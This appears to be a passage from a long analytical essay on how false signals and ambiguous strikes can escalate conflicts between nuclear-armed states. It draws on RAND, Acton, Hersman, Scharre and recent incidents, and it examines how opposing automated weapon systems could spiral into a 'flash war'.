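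Buying from several suppliers protects against shared errors less than one might expect. In an experiment published by John Knight and Nancy Leveson in 1986, students at two universities independently wrote 27 programs to the same specification for a simple, imaginary anti-missile system. Across a million test cases, the programs failed together far more often than they would have if their errors had been independent, because different people had made mistakes on the same hard cases. AI models seem to behave similarly. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Elliot Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 language models and found that, on one set of questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. The errors of more accurate models matched more closely, even when the models came from different companies. These models were answering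 test questions, so the 60 percent figure can't be applied to systems that interpret radar tracks or thermal images. But the study does suggest that having different suppliers is weak evidence that two systems will fail independently.

Engineers can test one shared model far more thoroughly than twenty separate ones, each with its own flaws, and when they find a flaw they can correct every copy within days. Until they find it, however, every copy remains vulnerable. An enemy who finds the flaw first could exploit it everywhere at once, and would have good reason to wait until doing so mattered most.

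*Algorithmic Fratricide* proposes that testers try to break each model before it is deployed, with the authority to block deployment, and that commanders know in advance when they may switch it off. The second proposal works only if the people at each post can still identify an aircraft or a convoy without the model. That takes practice, which is among the first things people drop when a machine is usually right.

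## How a tactical error acquires strategic meaning

The shootdowns over Iraq, the Red Sea and Kuwait did not widen any war. The victims belonged to the shooter's own side or to an ally, and their governments could accept that the shootdowns were mistakes. An opponent has less reason to accept that explanation. Iran's government called the destruction of Flight 655 deliberate, although the Pentagon's investigators found that it was a mistake. How far a mistake escalates a conflict depends on how the other side's leaders interpret it, and they often have little evidence besides the damage.

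*Dangerous Thresholds*, a 2008 RAND Corporation study, defines escalation as an increase in a conflict's intensity or scope that at least one side thinks has crossed a significant threshold. These thresholds exist only in people's minds, and the two sides may not share them. In 1995, NATO planners chose Tomahawk cruise missiles for an air-defence target in western Bosnia purely because they suited the job. Serbian and Bosnian Serb leaders, who had not seen cruise missiles used in that campaign before, saw their use as a major escalation.

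### One missile, five explanations

Imagine that two states, A and B, have fought for a week over a disputed island, and neither has attacked the other's mainland. Then a missile destroys a radar on B's mainland. At least five stories could explain it:

- **Deliberate escalation.** A's leaders know that B regards its mainland as off limits, and they order the strike to frighten it.
- **Inadvertent escalation.** A's leaders order the strike because the radar helps B to hit their ships. They think of it as part of the fight over the island and don't foresee that B will see the start of a bigger war.
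- **Accidental escalation.** A's crew aims at the island and the missile's guidance fails, or a technician launches it during maintenance. Nobody chose to hit the mainland.
- **Unauthorised escalation.** One of A's officers, who has lost friends in the fighting, fires the missile against orders.
- **Catalytic escalation.** A third state wants A and B to fight. It fires the missile itself from a submarine, or feeds A fake evidence that the radar is guiding an imminent attack.

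These labels overlap because they describe different aspects of an escalation. "Deliberate", "inadvertent" and "accidental" describe how the result relates to what somebody intended, while "unauthorised" is about who gave the order and "catalytic" is about who provoked the fight. The officer who fires against orders escalates deliberately, though his government does not. If A's leaders strike the radar because of the third state's fake evidence, the plot is catalytic, and their own decision is deliberate or inadvertent depending on whether they foresaw B's reaction. RAND counts an action as deliberate if the people who took it recognised that it *could* escalate the conflict. A government that expects B to tolerate the strike, but knows it might not, has therefore escalated deliberately if B retaliates.

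B's leaders see the same wrecked radar in all five stories.

A false signal can start any of these kinds of escalation. A counterfeit navigation signal can send a missile to the wrong place, causing accidental escalation. An out-of-date target file can omit a radar's second, more sensitive use, so the people who order its destruction escalate inadvertently. A false report of an attack can lead a government to retaliate deliberately. An officer who has lost contact with headquarters and hears that the capital has been destroyed might exceed his orders. A third state could plant any of these errors.

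Deliberate and inadvertent escalation call for different remedies. Threats can deter a government from escalating deliberately, but not inadvertently, because its leaders don't know they are escalating. RAND advises informing them rather than frightening them. If a false report has convinced leaders that they are under attack, threats may even do harm, because the leaders will probably take them as confirmation.

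RAND gives China's entry into the Korean War in 1950 as an example of inadvertent escalation. The UN side had considered and dismissed the possibility that China would intervene if UN forces advanced north. Beijing had tried to warn against the advance, but its warnings were too subtle, and it did not realise that Washington had not understood them. For decades, historians assumed that the threshold for Chinese intervention was the Yalu River, on the Chinese border, but Chinese records later suggested that it was the 38th parallel, far to the south.

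*Wars Are Not Accidents*, from the MIT Center for International Studies, argues that truly inadvertent wars are rare and that few conflicts have begun without policymakers' authorisation. Korea is consistent with this, because China's leaders authorised their intervention. Washington had misjudged what they would authorise. If a false signal led to war, it would probably also do so by misleading leaders into authorising it.

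### When one radar has two jobs

In *Inadvertent Nuclear War?* (1982), the political scientist Barry Posen gave the original account of how a conventional war could turn nuclear in this way. He warned that the pressures of a major conventional war could drive leaders towards decisions they did not intend or want. His case was a war between NATO and the Soviet bloc. NATO would have wanted to destroy Soviet air-defence radars so that its aircraft could get through, and its navies would have attacked submarines in the Arctic, including those that carried Soviet nuclear missiles. Moscow would have seen its warning system and its means of retaliation shrink at the same time. Soviet leaders might then have feared an American nuclear first strike that they would soon be unable to answer, and used nuclear weapons while they still could.

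In Posen's scenario, NATO has in fact destroyed the radars, and the Soviet leaders misjudge only its intent. A false signal could produce the same fear without an attack. If a warning satellite failed on its own in the second week of a war, its owners might well conclude that the enemy had disabled it.

The modern name for the underlying problem is entanglement, the sharing of satellites, radars, bases or command systems between nuclear and conventional forces. James Acton, a physicist at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, has developed the argument furthest, in *Escalation Through Entanglement* (2018), and in *For Better or for Worse* (2019). It has five premises:

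1. Nuclear forces depend increasingly on satellites, radars and communication links that conventional forces also use.
2. In a conventional war, an opponent has good military reasons to attack these systems. Acton calls such strikes "incidental attacks".
3. An incidental attack weakens nuclear command or warning, whatever the attacker intended.
4. The victim's leaders cannot be sure of the attacker's purpose and may assume the worst.
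5. The steps they take to protect themselves, such as dispersing missiles or making nuclear threats, look to the attacker like preparations for nuclear use.

Good evidence supports the first three premises. *Reducing the Risks from Nuclear Entanglement* (Acton, Li and Zhao, 2018) points out that the United States openly uses the same satellites and radars to warn of nuclear attack and to alert its defences against conventional missiles. Russian warning radars also track objects in space, so the United States might bomb them to protect its own satellites. China reveals less about its systems. The last two premises are judgements about how frightened people behave, and no war between great powers has tested them.

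The fear would differ by country. Chinese or Russian leaders might worry that they were about to lose their nuclear weapons, an effect known as crisis instability. Americans have less reason to worry about that, but they might mistake an attack on their warning satellites for the start of a nuclear strike, which Acton and colleagues call misinterpreted warning. American planners also hope to limit the damage of any nuclear war by destroying the enemy's missiles first. Finding mobile missiles takes sophisticated satellites and communications, and if those came under attack, American leaders might decide to act before they lost the chance.

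New weapons can give existing sensors a second use. Long-range hypersonic gliders would be largely invisible to the ground radars that watch for ballistic missiles, so early-warning satellites are the best existing way to detect a launch. Acton argues that if the United States fields conventional gliders, Russian warning satellites that may have had no role in conventional war will gain one, and American commanders will have a reason to attack them.

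Most of this debate took place among Americans until *Entanglement*, by Dvorkin, Topychkanov and colleagues, set out Russian and Chinese views. Acton and colleagues write that people in China and Russia do not generally see inadvertent escalation as a serious risk, and they think this lack of concern makes it more likely. Leaders who don't believe an opponent could hit a nuclear system by mistake will assume the strike was deliberate.

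### Guessing what is on the missile

Weapons can be ambiguous too. Every American, Russian and Chinese aircraft with a nuclear role can also carry conventional weapons, and China's DF-26 missile can take either kind of warhead. In *Is It a Nuke?*, Acton (2020) uses terms from medical testing to describe the resulting errors. Mistaking a conventional weapon for a nuclear one is a false positive, and the reverse is a false negative.

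Acton thinks the time before a missile launch is more dangerous than the missile's flight, which most writers had worried about. Once a missile is in the air, the target's leaders have minutes and can do little except wait or fire back, and only the United States and Russia have the equipment and procedures to order a nuclear response before impact. Before launch, the doubt can last for weeks. Leaders then have time for many milder steps, such as raising alert levels or moving missiles, and they are more likely to take one of these than to start a nuclear war.

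His main historical example dates from October 1973, near the end of a war between Israel and a coalition of Arab states. American sensors detected radiation that seemed to come from a Soviet freighter, the *Mezhdurechensk*, on its way to Egypt. On 26 October the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) told President Nixon that the ship was "probably" carrying nuclear warheads. Four days later it said only that there was "at least the possibility" of this. Tests later showed that the detector often registered radiation that wasn't there, and no evidence of such a shipment has emerged from Moscow.

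The United States had already put its nuclear forces on alert on 24 October, and the Soviet Union may have begun preparing some of its missiles in response. The alert was also meant to warn Moscow not to send troops to Egypt, so it might have happened without the detector. But the defence secretary, James Schlesinger, said at the time that "other indicators" had contributed, and Acton is almost certain that he meant the supposed warheads. If so, the faulty detector helped cause the alert.

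Acton also concludes that being unsure what a missile carries may be safer than being wrong about it. Leaders who know that they can't tell may hesitate to attack the missile, but they tend to resolve the doubt by assuming that the warhead is nuclear. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the defence secretary, Robert McNamara, argued that Soviet MiG-21 fighters in Cuba must have nuclear bombs if the missiles there had nuclear warheads, though he knew that the intelligence was thin. The Americans also made the opposite mistake that year. They judged Soviet coastal defence missiles in Cuba to be conventional and planned an invasion without knowing that about eighty of them had nuclear warheads.

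### Leaders read more than hardware

President Kennedy disagreed with McNamara about the MiGs. He thought they probably carried ordinary "iron bombs", because he could not imagine the Soviet Union letting a nuclear war begin in such a "half-assed way". He had no better information about the aircraft, but he considered what the Soviet leaders would be trying to achieve.

Kroenig and Massa (2021) generalize this reasoning in *Are Dual-Capable Weapon Systems Destabilizing?* They think that theories of entanglement rest on "use it or lose it", which they call a false dilemma. A leader who fears for his nuclear weapons can also negotiate, retaliate with conventional forces, hide his missiles or send his submarines to sea. Firing first at a country that can fire back would bring on the attack he fears. He may not have time to fire first anyway. A bomber flying at 1,000 kilometres an hour that appears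 on radar 100 kilometres away will arrive in six minutes, and it is hard to imagine a government identifying it, deciding on nuclear war and carrying out the order by then. They add that states have used and threatened dual-capable weapons for decades, including in the Cold War, the 1991 Gulf War and the rivalry between India and Pakistan, and that no leader has responded with nuclear weapons.

Russian bombers that can carry nuclear weapons routinely patrol near NATO's borders, so seeing one is weak evidence of an attack.

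Kroenig and Massa's argument is less persuasive as a reply to Acton, who thinks a spiral of alerts, threats and attacks on command systems is more likely than a sudden nuclear launch. They allow that steps such as raising alert levels or delegating launch authority could make an accident more likely, and say this may deserve further study. The historical record they use also lacks the most relevant case, because no two nuclear powers have fought a long conventional war in which one systematically attacked the other's shared satellites and radars.

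The two sides disagree most about whether leaders will read the context correctly. Kennedy could reason about Soviet aims because he had days and the basic facts were clear. In a networked war, leaders would learn much of the context from the same displays that carried the false signal. If jamming, a lost satellite and an unexplained missile track all appeared within an hour, the context itself would look like an attack, even if the three events shared a harmless cause or were unrelated.

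### Ladders and wormholes

*Dangerous Thresholds* argues that escalation often happens by mistake, and compares it to crossing a treacherous mountainside with the worst outcome at the bottom. In 1965 the strategist Herman Kahn had described escalation as a ladder of 44 rungs, leading from a minor crisis to all-out nuclear war. *Dangerous Thresholds* objects that nobody can fall up a ladder, and Kahn's image also suggests that states climb one step at a time and know which step they are on.

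In *Wormhole Escalation in the New Nuclear Age* (2020), Rebecca Hersman, then at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, compares escalation to travel through a wormhole, a hypothetical tunnel between distant points in space. She argues that a crisis can move from an act well below the level of open war to a strategic confrontation without the conventional fighting in between. She sees three ways this can happen: disinformation and cyber operations that reach into a country's institutions, warning and command systems with both nuclear and conventional roles, and small nuclear powers that draw in large ones.

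Her wormhole image shows how one act can be at two levels of escalation at once, which the images of a ladder and a slope cannot. When a drone hits a radar that tracks both aircraft and nuclear missiles, the attacker has taken a small step in a local fight, but the defender has lost part of its nuclear warning. On a ladder, both sides would have to put that act on the same rung. Governments that expect a ladder will also watch for mobilisation and heavy fighting as signs of worse to come, and those signs would be missing in a wormhole crisis.

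Hersman's idea of wormhole escalation does not explain when a wormhole opens, and almost any surprising crisis could be called one afterwards. Hersman probably also exaggerates how separate nuclear and conventional systems used to be. As Acton notes, the B-29 bombers that dropped the first atomic bombs were designed to carry conventional ones.

Hersman's example of disinformation out of control is the 2019 crisis between India and Pakistan. False stories spread on both sides, and the two governments still disagree about whether India shot down a Pakistani F-16. But Hersman suggests that this disagreement may have let each government claim victory and stop fighting. She has some reason to consider that a shaky foundation for peace, but in this case false information seems to have helped end the crisis.

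Hersman and Acton also differ on the remedy. Acton wants states to separate some systems, or at least design them so that an opponent has less reason to attack them. Hersman thinks separation is no longer practical as the main solution because conventional and nuclear forces now need each other's sensors. She would rather have leaders rehearse such crises.

### From a jammed drone to a nuclear alert

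Suppose that A and B both have nuclear weapons and their troops are skirmishing along a shared land border. A false signal could spread from the electromagnetic spectrum to the air domain and then to nuclear warning in five steps, each of which depends on somebody believing something untrue.

| What happens | The false belief | What could stop it |
|---|---|---|
| B jams satellite navigation near the border, and one of A's surveillance drones drifts across. | A's operators believe the drone is still on their side. | A backup that calculates position from the drone's own movements, or a rule that turns it back when signals look wrong |
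| The drone nears an air base, and B's air-defence crew fires at it. | The crew believe that A sent an armed drone on purpose. | A call from B's own jamming unit, or a pilot who flies up to look |
| A's display shows a missile close to a crewed patrol aircraft, and A's commanders decide to retaliate. | They believe that B fired at the crewed aircraft. | A radio call to the aircraft, or a look at where the missing drone was |
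| A destroys the radar that guided B's missile. | A's planners believe that the radar serves only air defence. | A target list that marks nuclear-warning radars and requires a political leader's approval to hit them |
| B's leaders lose warning from one direction and put nuclear missiles on alert. | They believe that A is blinding them before a nuclear attack. | Satellites that show no launch, the absence of nuclear preparations in A, or a message from A's leaders |

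The drone drifts by accident. A strikes the radar deliberately but does not intend the nuclear effect, and B's leaders then raise the alert on purpose. B's jamming unit knows that nearby drones are losing their way, and that information could stop the second step. Whether the air-defence crew hear about it depends on how well B's network works, so a better network would help here.

The five checks are easy and fairly ordinary, and all of them must fail before a stray drone leads to a nuclear alert. In an invented example, if each check failed independently one time in five, this would happen about once in 3,000 times. If fear and haste raised the chance of failure to one in two at every step, it would happen once in 32 times. The risk therefore depends heavily on how fearful and hurried people are when the first drone arrives. Even then, the result is an alert, and alerts have ended without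 war before.

### Stray drones over NATO states

On the night of 9 to 10 September 2025, during a large Russian attack on Ukraine, about 20 Russian drones crossed into Poland. Polish and allied aircraft shot some of them down. The incident tested the first two steps of the chain.

Belarus, Russia's ally, said that electronic jamming had sent the drones off course and that it had warned Poland about them. Poland's top general confirmed the warning, which had surprised him. Russia said it had planned no strikes on Polish targets. President Trump suggested the incursion might have been a mistake, but the Polish prime minister, Donald Tusk, flatly disagreed.

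Poland argued that the incursion was deliberate partly because 20 drones seemed less likely than one to have strayed by accident. But if one jammer or spoofed signal affected a whole group on the same route, 20 strays would be little more surprising than one. Still, some of the drones flew so far into Poland that loss of navigation alone seems an incomplete explanation. Russia could also have sent them to test NATO's response, in which case the claim about jamming was itself the false signal. The public evidence does not settle whether the incursion was deliberate.

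The incident stayed small for reasons largely unrelated to its cause. Many of the drones appear to have been unarmed decoys, and nobody died. Poland requested consultations under Article 4 of NATO's treaty but did not invoke Article 5, the collective defence clause. NATO aircraft fired at the drones but did not attack the launch sites in Russia. The allies then strengthened their air defences in the east, and they could do all of this without agreeing on what Russia had intended.

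The first accounts blamed a drone for the worst damage on the ground, which was to a house in the village of Wyryki. A Polish minister later said that a missile from a Polish aircraft had probably hit it. If people had died there, Poland's government would have faced demands to respond to a Russian attack on a family home before anyone had established whose weapon it was.

In March 2026, drones again came down in NATO states, this time Ukrainian drones in Finland and the Baltic countries, during Ukrainian attacks on Russian ports on the Gulf of Finland. Kyiv apologised to Finland and named Russian jamming as the most likely cause. The drones were at least as dangerous as those that had crossed into Poland, but governments treated them as a safety problem because they knew whose drones they were and nobody suspected Ukraine of attacking Finland.

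### A missile that India did not mean to fire

On 9 March 2022 an Indian BrahMos cruise missile flew into Pakistan at supersonic speed and crashed near the town of Mian Channu, about 124 kilometres past the border. It was unarmed and killed nobody. Pakistan's military said that its radars had tracked the missile and that it had spent less than four minutes in Pakistani airspace.

India said nothing publicly for two days. It then announced that a "technical malfunction" during routine maintenance had caused an accidental launch. In August it dismissed three air force officers for departing from standard procedures. Both accounts describe an accident, but the first blames equipment and the second blames the officers. India has never suggested that the officers meant to fire, which would have made the launch unauthorised.

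Pakistan's radar picture was correct, so only India's intent was in doubt. A single missile that did not explode and was not followed by others would have been a strange way to start a war, and Pakistan's leaders could reason about it much as Kennedy had about the MiGs. They also had no means of launching a nuclear response in under four minutes. Once the missile had landed, they could inspect the crater and had no further attack to respond to. News reports later claimed that Pakistan had prepared to fire a similar missile back but held off because something seemed wrong. Neither government has confirmed this.

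India and Pakistan were at peace when India accidentally fired the missile. During the fighting of May 2025, the same missile would have arrived among many others, and Pakistan would have had no grounds to single it out as an accident. India's silence would also have mattered more. Pakistan complained that India had not used the hotline between the two armies, a safeguard that can only work if the side at fault admits its mistake quickly.

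### Ukraine's strikes on Russian radars and bombers

In May 2024 Ukrainian drones hit an early-warning radar at Armavir in southern Russia, and a few days later attacked another near Orsk, more than 1,000 kilometres from the front. Satellite images showed damage at Armavir, but any damage at Orsk was hard to see. Russia's published nuclear policy already listed attacks on sites needed for a nuclear response among the possible grounds for using nuclear weapons. The attacks were close to the fourth step of the chain, except that Ukraine attacked the radars on purpose.

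American officials were worried and said the radars had played no part in the war against Ukraine, but a Ukrainian official said they monitored Ukrainian military activity. Radars of this type search high above the horizon, so they can't detect low-flying drones. Analysts disagreed about whether Armavir's could detect ballistic missiles fired at Crimea. If even the United States and Ukraine could not agree on a radar's purpose, an opponent in the middle of a war might easily misjudge it.

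On 1 June 2025 Ukraine went further, smuggling drones into Russia in trucks and launching them at several air bases, including some that housed nuclear-capable bombers. Ukraine claimed to have hit 41 aircraft. American officials estimated that about 20 were hit and perhaps 10 of those destroyed. Trump's envoy Keith Kellogg warned that attacking part of a country's nuclear forces raised the risk, because nobody could know how the other side would respond. The two sides held scheduled talks in Istanbul on 2 June, and Russia responded to the attack with heavy conventional strikes on Ukrainian cities, much like those it had already been making.

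These attacks count against the idea that striking a nuclear system automatically leads to a nuclear crisis, and Kroenig and Massa could fairly add them to their list. The bombers had been firing conventional missiles at Ukraine for years, so Ukraine's motive was obvious. Russia also kept its land-based missiles and submarines.

The strikes are a weak test of Acton's argument, though. Ukraine has no nuclear weapons, so Russian leaders had no reason to think it was blinding them before a nuclear attack. They could have suspected only the United States of that, and its officials were publicly uneasy about the strikes. If American missiles had hit Armavir during a war between NATO and Russia, the gap in Russia's radar coverage would have been the same, but Russian leaders could have seen it as preparation for a nuclear attack. The absence of a visible alert is reassuring, but outsiders can't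 rule out that Russia's nuclear forces went on alert in private.

### The strikes near Pakistan's nuclear command

The war between India and Pakistan in May 2025 is a better test, since both have nuclear weapons. India blamed Pakistan for an attack in April that killed 26 people, most of them tourists, in Indian-administered Kashmir. On 7 May, India struck sites in Pakistan that it said belonged to militants, and called the strikes "focused, measured and non-escalatory". Pakistan, which had lost civilians far from the disputed territory, called them an act of war. These opposing descriptions of the same strikes clearly illustrate RAND's point about thresholds.

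Three days later India hit several Pakistani air bases, including Nur Khan in Rawalpindi. The base is near the headquarters of the Strategic Plans Division, which manages Pakistan's nuclear arsenal. India presented the strikes as attacks on air bases, and Nur Khan was a useful conventional target. Pakistani leaders could also have read the strikes as a warning that India could destroy their nuclear command.

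How they read them is disputed. That morning, Pakistan's military announced that the prime minister had called a meeting of the National Command Authority, the body that controls nuclear weapons. The defence minister then said that no such meeting had taken place or was planned. The announcement may have been a signal to India and the United States, or the result of confusion. A ceasefire followed the same afternoon. American officials thought their alarm over the nuclear danger had helped bring it about, while India maintained that the two armies had arranged it directly.

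A false nuclear rumour did spread, but only after the strikes, when social media posts claimed that India had hit a nuclear storage site in the Kirana Hills and that radiation was leaking. An Indian air marshal denied attacking the place, and the International Atomic Energy Agency said it knew of no leak from any nuclear facility in Pakistan. The agency had no stake in the fight and could contradict the rumour within days in 2025, whereas American leaders in 1973 had only one doubtful detector to consult about Soviet warheads. Even so, a few days would have been too long if Pakistan's leaders had believed the rumour on the morning of 10 May.

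Both governments declared victory, as they had in 2019, which probably made it easier to stop fighting. Neither side's known decisions depended on a false report about nuclear weapons, so the war shows that leaders could contain a strike near a nuclear headquarters when they knew roughly what had happened. It is weaker evidence of what they would have done if they had been mistaken.

Two months later Rana Sanaullah, an adviser to Pakistan's prime minister, said the military had 30 to 45 seconds to judge whether the BrahMos missile heading for Nur Khan carried a nuclear warhead. He was a politician describing a crisis that his side claimed to have handled well, and Pakistan could not have launched its own missiles in that time anyway. But if his estimate was even roughly right, leaders had no time to meet, compare reports or telephone New Delhi before impact, and only machines or officers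 authorized in advance could have acted.

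## How opposing automated systems could escalate without a decision to do so

A government that expects to have less than a minute to judge an incoming missile, as Pakistan's may have had at Nur Khan, can accept the risk or let software respond. If two hostile governments both chose software, each side's system would react to what the other's had just done, and the fighting might grow before anyone understood how it began. Writers on autonomous weapons call this hypothetical conflict a "flash war", after the "flash crashes" in which trading programs have sent share prices tumbling within minutes.

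### The argument and its premises

Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, has probably done the most to spread the idea of a "flash war", in which opposing automated systems escalate a conflict without anyone deciding to. He wrote in *A Million Mistakes a Second* (Foreign Policy, 2018) that "a flash war would be downright disastrous". His earlier *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Center for a New American Security, 2016) extends Charles Perrow's theory of normal accidents to systems that face an enemy. Everyone who works at a nuclear plant wants it to run safely, but in war each side hides its software from the other and looks for ways to make the other's fail.

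In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability* (2017), the physicist Jürgen Altmann and the political scientist Frank Sauer imagine two states in a severe crisis with swarms of armed drones close to each other. The software has a split second to evade or fire back when it detects signs of an attack, because a swarm that waits may not survive. A sensor could start the shooting by mistaking a glint of sunlight for a rocket flame. Altmann and Sauer argue that neither side could test beforehand how the two swarms would interact. They limit their argument to opponents who both have such weapons.

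The argument has five premises:

1. Each side lets software respond to some threats without waiting for a person.
2. Each side's response reaches the other side's sensors as a new threat.
3. The two sets of rules amplify, which means that together they return more force than they receive.
4. The exchange grows faster than people can understand it and stop it.
5. By the time they stop it, the damage has crossed a threshold beyond which leaders treat the fight as a war, or as a much bigger war.

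If any of these fails, the result is a smaller accident, or a war that somebody chose.

### How two sensible rules can run away

In the spring of 2011, Amazon listed two new copies of *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print biology book, for more than a million dollars each. The biologist Michael Eisen worked out why in *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies* (2011). Once a day, one seller set its price at 0.9983 times the other's, presumably to be slightly cheaper. The other seller then set its price at 1.270589 times the first's. Eisen guessed that this seller didn't own a copy and would have had to buy one if a customer ordered it. Both rules made commercial sense, but each daily round multiplied the prices by

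0.9983 × 1.270589 ≈ 1.268

and so they doubled about every three days. The higher price peaked on 18 April at the figure in Eisen's title. The next day somebody had evidently noticed, because the first seller's price fell to $106.23 and the other's soon followed it down to $134.97.

Altmann and Sauer use this price spiral as a civilian example of runaway algorithms. It illustrates the third premise well, since neither seller wanted a price that no one would pay. But it is poor evidence for the fourth, because the sellers probably had seven weeks to look at their own listings. At the observed rate, the price would have taken about 51 daily rounds to climb from $135 to its peak.

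The same arithmetic applies to force. Suppose that A's systems answer whatever they detect with 1.2 times as much force, and B's systems do the same. A full exchange, with one response from each side, multiplies the force by 1.44. In general:

force after n exchanges = first act × (a × b)ⁿ

Here a and b are the two sides' multipliers. If each exchange multiplies the force by 1.44, the force after six exchanges is about nine times that of the first act. If B answers at 0.8, each exchange multiplies the force by 0.96, and the fighting slowly fades.

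| A's multiplier | B's multiplier | Growth per exchange | Force after six exchanges (first act = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.44 | 8.9 |
| 1.5 | 0.8 | 1.20 | 3.0 |
| 2.0 | 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| 1.2 | 0.8 | 0.96 | 0.8 |

Whether the fighting grows depends only on the product of the two multipliers, so restraint on one side can offset aggressiveness on the other. But each government knows only its own multiplier and must guess the other's. Even an exchange that fades can do great harm. If the product were 0.96, the two sides would together deliver at least 45 times the force of the first act before the fighting died out.

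Response speed determines how long people have to step in, although it does not appear in the formula. At a factor of 1.44 per exchange, the force grows tenfold in a little over six exchanges, or about 13 responses. That takes almost two weeks if each response takes a day, which leaves time for telephone calls, but only about 13 seconds if each takes a second.

A false signal supplies only the first input. Suppose A's radar shows an attack that never happened, and A's systems fire at B. From then on, both sides detect real attacks. A's officers may discover the mistake a minute later, but B's systems still have a real attack to answer. The size of the false signal matters little. If the product of the two sides' response ratios is 1.44, doubling the false signal brings the fighting to any given level only about two exchanges sooner. If the product is below 1, the fighting fades whatever the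 size of the signal. Better sensors would therefore make such exchanges start less often, but stopping them from growing requires changing the rules of response.

An error that recurs in every round, by contrast, changes the multipliers. If both sides mean to answer each attack with 0.9 times its force, the fighting should fade. But if both overestimate every attack by 25 percent, they will answer with 1.125 times its force, and each exchange will multiply the force by about 1.27, the same rate at which the price of the fly book grew.

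An enemy who knows the systems' rules could also supply the first input on purpose. Scharre calls exploiting a system's predictable reactions behavioural hacking. Leys's *Autonomous Weapon Systems, International Crises, and Anticipatory Self-Defense* lists it, along with competing algorithms, among the ways such weapons could worsen a crisis. Eisen and the people he talked to started thinking about how to exploit the two booksellers as soon as they had worked out their pricing formula.

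### What trading programs did in 2010 and 2013

On 6 May 2010 the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of large American companies, lost nearly 10 percent of its value in minutes. Staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission published their findings that September in the *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* (2010). According to CNAS's summary, the crash began when one investor's program sold in 20 minutes what would normally have taken several hours to sell. High-frequency traders' programs reacted to the sale and drove the price down.

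The investor was selling 75,000 futures contracts tied to the S&P 500 share index. According to CME Group (2010), which runs the exchange where the contracts traded, the selling program aimed to make up 9 percent of the trading volume. A rule like that is a market example of the second premise, because the program sells more when other programs trade more.

CME Group denied that the seller was to blame. By its figures, the seller accounted for less than 5 percent of sales during the steepest three and a half minutes of the fall, and sold more than half of its contracts while prices were rising again. The company had an interest in defending its market and its customer, but its figures are specific and consistent with a runaway, which a small push can start. In 2015 American prosecutors charged a London trader with manipulating the market, and a CFTC official called him "at least significantly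 responsible" for an imbalance of orders that helped cause the crash. Five years after the crash, people who had time to study the trading records still disagreed about its cause, and a commander in a fight at machine speed would have far less information to work with.

The fall ended with an automatic pause. Duffy (2010), testifying to the US Senate for CME Group, described a drop of 12.75 points, or a little over 1 percent, within about half a second. The drop triggered a safeguard that stopped trading in the contracts for five seconds. Buyers came back and the price began to recover. Nobody can work out what is wrong with a market in five seconds, so the pause presumably worked mainly by interrupting the programs' reactions to each other.

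Unlike the 2010 crash, the brief stock market fall of 23 April 2013 began with false news. At 1:07 or 1:08 p.m., hackers used the Associated Press's Twitter account to report two explosions at the White House and an injury to President Obama. The Dow fell from 14,697 to 14,554, about 1 percent, and recovered within five minutes, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Stocks surge after fake tweet scare*. The public broadcaster KQED cites a Reuters estimate that the drop briefly wiped $136.5 billion off the S&P 500. The Associated Press (2013) announced at 1:12 that the message was false.

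*Hoax Shows Growth in Algorithmic Trading* (Rogow, 2013) reports that a program searching the news for combinations such as "explosion" and "White House" set off the selling. Two weeks later, regulators had still not identified whose program it was. In *Social Media, Financial Algorithms and the Hack Crash*, Karppi and Crawford are more cautious, pointing out that the event's speed and the software's secrecy make it difficult to say what caused what.

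The false Associated Press tweet is the market case closest to a false signal in a military network. One wrong report from a trusted source set off sales by people or programs that had no other evidence. The correction worked quickly because the Associated Press could disown the message and the traders could undo their sales by buying the shares back. If the response had been missile strikes, they would have gone on for four or five minutes before the correction, and the other side would have had its own reasons to continue.

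### Why nobody can halt trading in a war

In 2010 regulators introduced a similar pause, called a circuit breaker, for individual shares. If a share's price moved 10 percent within five minutes, exchanges across the United States had to stop trading it for the next five (CNNMoney, *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'*, 2010). Circuit breakers limit runaway price moves but don't prevent them. Scharre notes that exchanges triggered more than 1,000 circuit breakers on a single day in August 2015.

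A circuit breaker relies on the exchange, which can refuse trades because they pass through it. A halt applies to every trader at once, so nobody loses by being the first to stop. Exchanges can also cancel trades that were clearly mistakes. They still had trouble coordinating with each other, and after the crash CME Group urged regulators to require the same kind of pause in every market for shares and their derivatives.

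Two armies at war have no equivalent of a stock exchange that can halt trading. Scharre writes that "in war, there is no arbiter to call 'time out'", and Altmann and Sauer similarly say that nobody has authority over states. A government that pauses its weapons has to trust the enemy to pause too, and a missile strike can't be reversed the way an exchange can cancel a trade.

A state could still build a circuit breaker into its own forces, as an article from the University of Pennsylvania's Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law suggests. For example, a ship's defences might fire ten times on their own and then wait for an officer to renew their authority. In the amplification model, one such limit is enough to end the exchange, because once A's systems stop firing, B's have nothing to respond to. This assumes that B's systems are only reacting. If B's leaders have ordered an attack, the limit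 leaves A's ship undefended after ten shots until an officer renews the authority. A's commanders couldn't know in advance whether they would face an automated exchange or a deliberate attack, so they would be tempted to set the limit high, or to switch it off in a crisis, when they would need it.

### Would armed forces let software fire?

In most armed forces, the rules of engagement, which are the orders on when a unit may fire, leave the decision to attack with a person. In an interview recorded in October 2025 by 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, Scharre said that warships and air-defence batteries had had automatic modes since at least the 1980s but had seldom used them in conflicts. He also argued for keeping people in charge, because an officer told to defend himself without starting a war will interpret that vague order sensibly, and Scharre is not confident that a machine would.

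Some other writers expect this caution to last. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* observes that militaries are often conservative about adopting new capabilities, and that governments confident their nuclear forces could survive a first strike have less reason to take dangerous risks with nuclear uses of AI.

Jon Lindsay, a political scientist, raises a deeper objection in *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (2023), which divides a decision into data, prediction, judgement and action. AI makes prediction easier, but it needs plenty of representative data, and it needs people to have settled what they want. Companies can often provide both because they work within stable institutions, such as shared technical standards and enforceable contracts. War tends to destroy such stability. Wars are rare and differ from one another, the enemy changes its methods on purpose,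 and even people on the same side disagree about their aims. Lindsay also doubts that war at machine speed will ever arrive. Machine learning works best when the thing it has learned doesn't change quickly, so if AI did speed up war, it would undermine one of the conditions it depends on.

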